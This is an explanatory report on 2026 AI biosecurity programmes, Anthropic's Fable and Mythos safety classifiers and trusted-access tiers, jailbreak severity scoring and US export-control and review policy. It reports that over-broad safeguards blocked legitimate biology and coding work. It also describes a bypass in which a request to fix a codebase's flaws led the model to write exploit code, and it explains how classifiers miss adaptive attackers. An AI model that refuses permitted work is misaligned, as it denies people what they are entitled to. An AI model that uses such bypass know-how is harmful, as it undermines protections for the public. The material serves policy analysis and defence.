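AI companies began several programmes for defenders in 2026. In May OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted developers free access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research. The developer programme is open to qualified applicants from any country. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced that the model would also be available to selected American and allied government bodies and to CEPI, which was then working on a vaccine for an Ebola outbreak.

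Google DeepMind followed in July with a programme for surveillance, vaccine design and outbreak response. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that the company had formed more than 15 partnerships with governments and researchers over the previous year and was giving trusted partners wider access to its models.

The largest plan is Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent laboratory that will look for new biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office announced it in October (*Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million between them in credits, model access and technical help rather than cash (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Credits will help with analysis and design, but the laboratory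 can't use them to pay for clinical trials or a factory. The announcement gave no start date, site or director.

None of these programmes has public results like Project Glasswing's count of patches. They have mostly announced who will get access, and it is too early to tell whether any of them has sped up the development of a vaccine or detected an outbreak.

### Why restriction matters more in biology

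People who defend software need the same abilities that attackers want, so shutting them out directly weakens their users' protection. In computing, this is why the argument relies so heavily on sharing.

Many biological defenders don't need the dangerous abilities. A laboratory can sequence sewage, and a government can stockpile masks, without a model that can help design a virus. Restricting such a model therefore harms defence less than it would in computing, and it prevents attacks whose damage would be much harder to repair. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took longer than that, even though developers knew from the start which virus they were fighting.

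Vaccine and drug developers have the strongest complaint about restrictions. In August Anthropic was still passing requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design from Fable 5 to a weaker model, and it acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional drug development. It gave live vaccines as an example of the difficulty, because scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. A restriction that keeps these researchers out for long delays the defences it is meant to allow time for, so they need some form of vetted access.

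Relying on restriction also leaves countries more exposed in biology than in cybersecurity if the restriction fails. Software owners can still install patches after attackers catch up, but a country that has not built its surveillance, stockpiles and vaccine factories by then will have to build them during an outbreak.

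## How do companies keep dangerous abilities from the public?

Companies that want to sell a powerful model without its most dangerous abilities run automated checks on what users ask, and relax those checks for people who can prove who they are and why they need the blocked abilities. The clearest example is Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but only vetted users get Mythos. Testers have found the safeguards hard to get around, but the safeguards also block a lot of harmless work. Anthropic's announcements do not give the share of dangerous requests that the safeguards miss in everyday use.

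### One model, two sets of safeguards

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely. Two months later, it found a way to sell most of such a model's abilities by releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a single model with different safeguards. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions ran without any intervention. In those sessions, Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

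The model that the public uses still has the dangerous abilities, because a developer can't easily separate hacking skill from general coding skill. A user who gets past the safeguards can therefore use those abilities.

### What happens to a request

Fable's most important safeguards are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that look dangerous. Anthropic was using classifiers in May 2025, with exemptions for some users. For Fable 5, it extended them to cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by distillation.

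Anthropic's system card for version 5.1 describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. First, a probe reads the numbers inside the model as it processes text, and uses them to pick out conversations related to cybersecurity from all those it screens. A separate language model then examines only these conversations, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. A request to write an exploit, for example, should reach the second stage and be blocked.

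Anthropic trained the second stage on examples of harmful conversations, then added attacks that its automated testing systems had generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works by itself, because those make large-scale abuse possible. For biology, Anthropic also wrote detailed rules on which topics to allow, asked experts to comment on them, and used the rules to produce the classifier's training examples.

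A blocked request usually goes to a weaker Claude model, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. This is called a fallback. The current version passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Developers who build their own products on Fable have to set up the fallback themselves.

A fallback model makes false alarms less disruptive, since the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. It can also limit what an attacker gains. The developer paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's attack tests on version 5.1, every successful break ran on the fallback model. Those attackers got past some safeguards, but only on a model that was less useful to them.

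Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. Requests range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between. Anthropic wants to block the ambiguous and harmful ones, but a classifier sometimes misjudges where a request belongs, so the company moves the cut-off closer to the harmless end. A harmful request then has to look much more innocent than it is to get through. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than at any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

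Besides using the classifiers, Anthropic trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. By default, it also keeps all Fable and Mythos conversations for 30 days so that it can look for misuse spread over many requests. It has promised to log every time a person looks at this data and not to train new models on it.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks answers within the safety margin, which are very unlikely to be dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

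Amazon researchers found a bypass in June that Anthropic considers minor, but the US government put export controls on both models in response. Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
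|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

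The first two criteria measure what an attacker gets, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the resulting Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4.

A jailbreak's score can change even if the technique stays the same. Its discoverability rises when someone posts it online, and its capability gain falls once a freely available model can do the same. The Amazon bypass scores low on capability gain because several weaker models could find the same flaws.

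A common scale would help governments and companies discuss new jailbreaks. But a developer that scores its own failures has a reason to score them low, so governments would need to be able to check the scores themselves. Anthropic has asked for criticism of the scale and opened a programme for security researchers to report suspected cyber jailbreaks.

The tests so far suggest that serious jailbreaks are hard to find. Before the June launch, outside researchers who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and did not find one. Another outside tester asked Fable 5 for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of the requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that by September, after more outside testing, the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity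 jailbreak.

These results have limits. A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person, and a government or large criminal group could spend far more. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a short testing period. Anthropic thinks making any model completely resistant is probably impossible, and aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

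### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless requests if malicious ones are rare. Suppose users send 10 million requests and 100 of them are malicious. A classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

malicious requests flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99

harmless requests flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000.

Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only one harmless request in 100,000.

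A wider safety margin makes this worse. Suppose it raises the share of malicious requests caught from 99% to 99.9% and the share of harmless requests flagged from 1% to 3%. The classifier then catches about one more malicious request and flags 200,000 more harmless ones. If each false alarm wastes five minutes of someone's time, that is about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of one person's working time. Preventing a biological attack would be worth far more than that, but preventing a minor break-in might not be worth it. This is a good reason to set a wider margin in biology than in computing.

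Companies can correct some of these errors by looking at a user's whole history. Someone whose homework question triggers a false alarm probably won't trigger many more, while an attacker who keeps trying may set off dozens. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that monitors accounts can close the attacker's account long before the hundredth attempt.

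But a professional who tests companies' defences will also set off dozens of alarms, because their requests resemble an attacker's. The classifier can use only the text of a request, so the company needs to know who is asking. If vetting could clear the people behind 80% of the false alarms in the example without clearing any attackers, about 20,000 false alarms would remain, and one flag in 200 would be correct. That is still a low share, but 80,000 harmless requests would get through.

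### How Anthropic moved the limits

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with broad restrictions and narrowed most of them over the next five months.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | What Fable still passed to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Almost all biology, most chemistry, and a wide range of cyber requests |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cyber classifier | The same, plus more harmless coding and debugging requests |
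| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Virology, toxicology, molecular design and other professional biology |
| 1 September | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code | Exploit writing, break-in tests, and searches for flaws in compiled programs |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 replaces 5.1 as the newest version | Many cyber and biology requests |

In July, Anthropic tightened the rules with a new classifier trained to stop the Amazon bypass. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but the change also caused more false alarms in routine programming. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

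The August update mainly helped students, doctors and people with everyday health questions, such as what a blood test result means. Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until it had a more precise biology classifier, but it estimated that this would delay the model by weeks or months for everyone. It released the model sooner and made biologists wait.

In September Anthropic began to let Fable users look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. It kept blocking searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Defenders usually have their own source code, while someone attacking another company's product often has only the compiled program. The rule is sensible, but it also hinders independent researchers who check commercial products for customers, because they don't have the source code either.

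In November, Anthropic kept the same basic design, offering Fable to everyone and Mythos only to organisations that apply and qualify (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

It is hard to tell from the percentages how much the classifiers improved. A classifier can trigger less often because it recognises harmless requests better, because the company has changed the rules, or because it misses more harmful requests. Anthropic describes the September figure as a cut in false alarms, but acknowledges that part of the cut came from allowing searches for flaws in source code. It did not publish the number of interventions before each change, so readers cannot use the percentages to calculate how many people were affected.

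The most important missing figure is the share of harmful requests that get through in real use. Version 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale on Anthropic's own collection of harmful cyber requests, which is encouraging, but real attackers can change their approach after seeing what the classifier blocks. Anthropic checked that August's biology classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't give a number.

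Anthropic may not know the real figure. In the example above, one malicious request is among the 9.9 million that the classifier did not flag. If reviewers read 100,000 of those at random, they would have about a 1% chance of finding it. A company can estimate the rate by having testers pose as attackers, but the result depends on how good the testers are.

### Anthropic's trusted access programmes

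A trusted access programme gives vetted users abilities that a company withholds from the public. Anthropic has one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. The cyber programme began with Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Mythos. Since October it has offered three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, and all of them now include Mythos.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
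|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it unlocks | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking suspected flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests on critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

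Individuals must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs further evidence, such as an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has public information about its services, employs two certified testers and can show a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government. Anthropic announced that members of Project Glasswing move into that tier.

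Some uses remain banned for everyone, including extortion, mass destruction of data, and attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own security work, so a firm that wants to use the programme for clients must apply again.

These checks show that applicants are real and competent, but reveal less about their intentions. A hostile government could set up a company that meets the requirements. Attackers could also steal a vetted user's login, and then they wouldn't need to find a jailbreak. Anthropic therefore requires members to log in with more than a password and to replace their access keys at least every seven days. Red Team members must also run background checks on their staff.

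Anthropic can also investigate what members of its cyber programme do, because they must let it retain their data unless their organisation already has an exemption. Businesses dislike this because their conversations may contain trade secrets or details of unpatched flaws. Anthropic is introducing a system in which customers keep the data on their own cloud storage while Anthropic's software checks it for misuse. By default, the customer's own staff review suspicious conversations. This protects privacy, but it works poorly if the reviewer is the person misusing the model.

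The Life Sciences Verification Program gives its members access to Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. Members still face the cyber safeguards, and members of the cyber programme still face the biology ones, so a stolen account from one programme should not unlock the other's abilities.

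Anthropic can also share some of the benefits of Mythos without giving people direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch. In one of these products, Claude Security, a business customer selects its own code, Mythos scans it, and the customer gets a list of flaws and possible fixes. The user can't ask Mythos for an exploit. It matters that customers scan only their own code, because an attacker could still use a list of flaws in someone else's.

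### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Machine Herald (2026) describes its three original levels of access. Ordinary users could use GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, while classifiers monitored them for cyber activity. People who verified their identity got more features for defensive work. The third level was for vetted security professionals whom OpenAI invited.

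In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with extra training for security work. Customers in the highest tiers could ask to use it, according to Slavina's *Advanced cybersecurity workflows unlocked in top Trusted Access tiers for OpenAI clients*. Anthropic instead gives vetted users the public model with fewer safeguards. A separate model lets a company add skills that the public version lacks, but the company then has another set of dangerous weights to protect.

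The programme is now called Daybreak Access. It has tiers named Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, presumably after the blue teams that defend and the red teams that attack in security exercises. OpenAI verifies members and sets security requirements for their accounts, as Anthropic does.

In biology, OpenAI gives access mostly to institutions. It says applicants to its trusted access programme must prove their identity, employer and authority to apply on the employer's behalf, and their research must fit the institution's mission. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers less restricted services to selected institutions that already have contracts with the company and meet its biosafety and security standards. OpenAI also runs a separate biodefence programme for GPT-Rosalind, similar to Google DeepMind's programme for trusted partners.

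### What legitimate users lose

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the safeguards' interventions became one of developers' major criticisms of Anthropic. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, said the interventions were part of the reason the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude.

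Anthropic replied that it had started cautiously and would reduce false alarms over time. Later changes support this, although the July classifier briefly made the problem worse. According to paddo, many users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned that month, until an outside tester found that the model was unchanged and the classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

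One set of Anthropic's test results gives a rough measure of how much safeguards lower a model's scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Since the two are the same model, the safeguards probably account for most of the difference. As paddo notes, the lost points came from tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. On a test of scientific computing in November, the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 was only 0.7 points. The tests are different, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the safeguards became more precise.

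Vetting can quickly unblock work for people who qualify. In the programme's early months, a security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) had work blocked in the morning and received approval that afternoon. The classifier had no information about who was asking, and Anthropic let the work continue once it knew. Red Team applications now take longer than the two-week target because so many firms have applied.

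This route is harder for other people to use. The cyber programme is closed to users on Anthropic's free plan, which may exclude some volunteers who maintain open-source software. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only organisations in the United States could use it. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some biologists with legitimate projects. A biologist without an institution doesn't qualify for either of its research access programmes.

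## How have governments decided who may use a model?

The US government has made most of these decisions in private, one company at a time. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to show officials their most cyber-capable models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to stop foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and it lifted the ban within three weeks. Neither measure is based on a law written for AI. The European Union has such a law, while Britain tests models by agreement with the companies.

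### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The government was already testing some models by agreement. In May the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Section 3 of the June order gave several agencies 60 days to build something more systematic.

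The agencies had to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the text published by the White House, a developer can ask whether a model it is building will be covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

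The threshold is based only on cyber abilities, so the scheme would not cover a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking. In practice, though, the same few models lead in both fields.

The 30-day review period comes before the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners, so outside defenders have to wait as well. If open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, a full 30-day review would use up an eighth of the defenders' head start. Defenders lose less time if the review runs while the developer is still preparing the launch.

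The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the order puts an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, in charge of judging commercial products. Because the tests are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and the public can't comment on the criteria. There are good reasons for some of this, since the NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency and a published test would show developers how to stay just below the threshold.

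Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit to release a model. David Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar, had secured a voluntary scheme and the 30-day limit while others pushed for a mandatory one, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). But the clause limits only section 3, and the order separately preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

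### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to immediately check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

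The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic said that night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that officials had described the problem only verbally and believed someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic understood the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

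This was the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic, weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

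Accounts of the bypass differ. Anthropic described the flaws it first saw as minor and already known. The law firm Mayer Brown, summarising press reports in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes a method that gave unrestricted access to the model's cyber abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic's comparison covers only the examples in Amazon's report, so it is weaker evidence about what the same method could have produced on other code. The government has not published its own assessment.

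The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June a second letter let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for the next few days selected organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use the safer Fable 5. This makes sense if officials trusted vetting users more than they trusted classifiers.

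On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block Amazon's method. It had also offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the tests. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, so it did not have full control over who used the model.

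### Is using a model an export?

US export law applies to knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian colleague in the same office, the law can treat this as sending the design to Canada, which is called a deemed export. The rule covers any release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, except permanent residents.

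The rule can apply to a company's internal use of a controlled model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a deemed export could occur when a foreign employee uses an internal tool that automatically sends requests to the model. The employee might not know which model the tool uses. The law firm calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

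The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The department cited two powers in the letter. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows controls where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks that public reports of the models' abilities give some factual support for this fear, but that using it to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world is unprecedented.

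The main legal difficulty is whether using a hosted model involves a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that people who use a hosted model never see its weights or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and for years it published opinions saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

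The government could reply that access amounts to release because users can copy a model by distillation. But the deemed export rule excludes finished programs, even though people can reverse-engineer them into something like their source code. Treating individual answers, such as an exploit, as the controlled technology would be easier to defend, but the letter restricted the models themselves.

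The critics have the stronger case under the existing rules. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department explicit power over remote access, which it would not need if it clearly had that power already. On 23 June, a customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's legal powers. The government lifted the controls a week later.

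Nationality is also a crude way to decide who is dangerous. The directive would have barred a British hospital's security team from using the model, but not an American criminal. Restricting by nationality makes more sense for keeping a model from foreign spies, though a spy could use an American's account.

### Was the directive justified?

The fullest public defence of the decision came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Members of a House committee asked him about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the government makes its own assessments and that the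 department's AI testing centre is responsible for them.

There is a reasonable case for acting before the evidence is complete, because the government can restore access to a hosted model in a few days, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid. That would justify a short suspension while experts checked Amazon's report. Keeping Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks is harder to justify if weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic says the testing centre's researchers later judged even the original safeguards extremely strong.

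Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the procedure and asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost every new release, because every company's safeguards have such weaknesses.

Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said they did not need to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

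Some critics suspected the directive was retaliation. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its Pentagon contract. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the directive was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Ball found it absurd to bar Britain from the best American models while favouring exports of advanced AI chips to China.

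The history is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show why officials acted. Two weeks after the directive, they also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, which suggests they were worried about powerful models in general, whatever they thought of Anthropic.

Other people blamed Anthropic's own warnings. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". This is a better explanation of the politics than a justification for the decision, because Anthropic's warnings in April were about a model without Fable's safeguards, and a warning is not evidence that a particular bypass is dangerous. But a company that asks the public to believe its warnings should expect that officials may not rely on what it says about its safeguards.

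Marcus, who had questioned the hype around Mythos, thought the directive would damage the American industry. He expected it to persuade Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home, and to make investors doubt that those companies were safe investments. Ball speculated that some people who fear AI, perhaps including Anthropic employees, might welcome the directive because it could slow development.

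### From a voluntary scheme to informal licensing

On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but said it changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

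Later that month, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials were dictating who got the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). That denial may be formally true, since OpenAI agreed to a request. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

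The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. It accepts that another administration might have restricted the same models for good reasons, but objects to one president holding this power in secret. In its hypothetical example, officials could quietly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay one company's model while letting a rival release its own.

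The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying that a document being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Outsiders know about the framework mainly through people who attended or heard about the briefings, according to *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

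| | The June order | The August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, with neither term clearly defined |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days, with a model as close to launch-ready as possible |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from several agencies |
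| Protecting the model | Confidentiality and security requirements | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Chosen jointly by the government and the developer | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

The limits on employees address a risk that remains even when a launch is delayed. A company can use an unreleased model internally for months, and a model that can hack may cause damage without reaching a customer. Nolan notes that an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

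The framework leaves out open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them once they are public. Their developers therefore avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the document published.

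The scheme has critics on both sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI. ARI, which favours stricter rules, argues that a rulebook meant to protect the public can't work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours lighter regulation, calls the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's rules.

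Keeping the tests secret is easier to defend than keeping the review procedure secret. Publishing a hacking test could help attackers or let developers prepare for it. Publishing how long a review lasts, who takes part and how a company can appeal would reveal no such secrets. It would also help smaller companies, which otherwise have to plan around rules that their largest competitors have already seen. The framework was still unpublished as of 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

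### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep powerful software from foreigners. Until 1996 it controlled exports of strong encryption under the same rules as weapons. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right secret key can read it. Banks and shops need it to protect their customers, but spies and criminals can also use it to hide their messages.

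For much of the decade, American companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer that tried a million a second would get through them all in 13 days. The same computer would need about 10²⁵ years for a 128-bit key, which companies could sell to Americans. Foreign customers therefore got protection that an intelligence agency could break and that a determined student could soon break too.

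The controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, because the rules did not restrict books. Foreign companies also wrote their own strong encryption, since the mathematics was public.

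By the end of the 1990s, limits on exporting encryption were hurting the people they were meant to protect. American companies were losing foreign sales, and online shopping across borders needed strong encryption at both ends. The government had made exceptions for banks, much as it now approves trusted partners, but ordinary websites and their customers needed protection too. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let companies export most retail encryption products, of any strength, to nearly every country after a one-time review.

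Some of the damage lasted until at least 2015, when researchers found that many websites still supported the weak export versions of encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using them. Some of the affected websites and users were American.

Girnus cites the encryption controls as a precedent that failed. The comparison is strongest where defenders abroad need the restricted product and can get something similar elsewhere. Kimi K2.7 succeeded on Amazon's examples, so a foreign alternative already existed in June, at least for those tasks.

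But hosted models are easier to control than encryption software was. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for the whole world in an evening, but no government could disable the copies of PGP that people already had. Training a frontier model also takes a large organisation and many chips, whereas a skilled programmer could write an encryption program from a textbook. And a model that writes exploits can directly harm other people, while encryption mainly protects its users. The 1990s are therefore a better guide to the drawbacks of shutting out foreign defenders than to how long a restriction on a hosted model can last.

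### Proposals for more lasting rules

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, officially named the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to adopt internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text states that it may make sense over time to turn these steps into law, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

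On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines of the end of the year for forming an internal team and hiring an auditor, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls include monitoring whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could catch a company that neglects its safeguards, but the accord does not settle when the government may restrict a model or who should have access to it.

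Dario Amodei proposed binding rules in November, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government would be able to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would go well beyond the June order, which is voluntary and concerns finished or nearly finished models.

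Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' December article *AI leaders beg*. The charge is that established companies want rules they can afford and their challengers can't. It is worth taking seriously because inspections and waiting periods cost a rich company relatively less. Amodei's rules target frontier developers, so they would spare most small companies, but they could still burden one trying to catch up. The existing arrangement has the same fault, because large companies helped shape the August framework and have read it, while many of their rivals have not.

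Members of Congress have proposed other ways to divide the power. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would move oversight of frontier models to a civilian-led federal system. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, wants decisions made outside the national security agencies, where people can see and question them. The Center for American Progress describes this bill and another, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at a solution that would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

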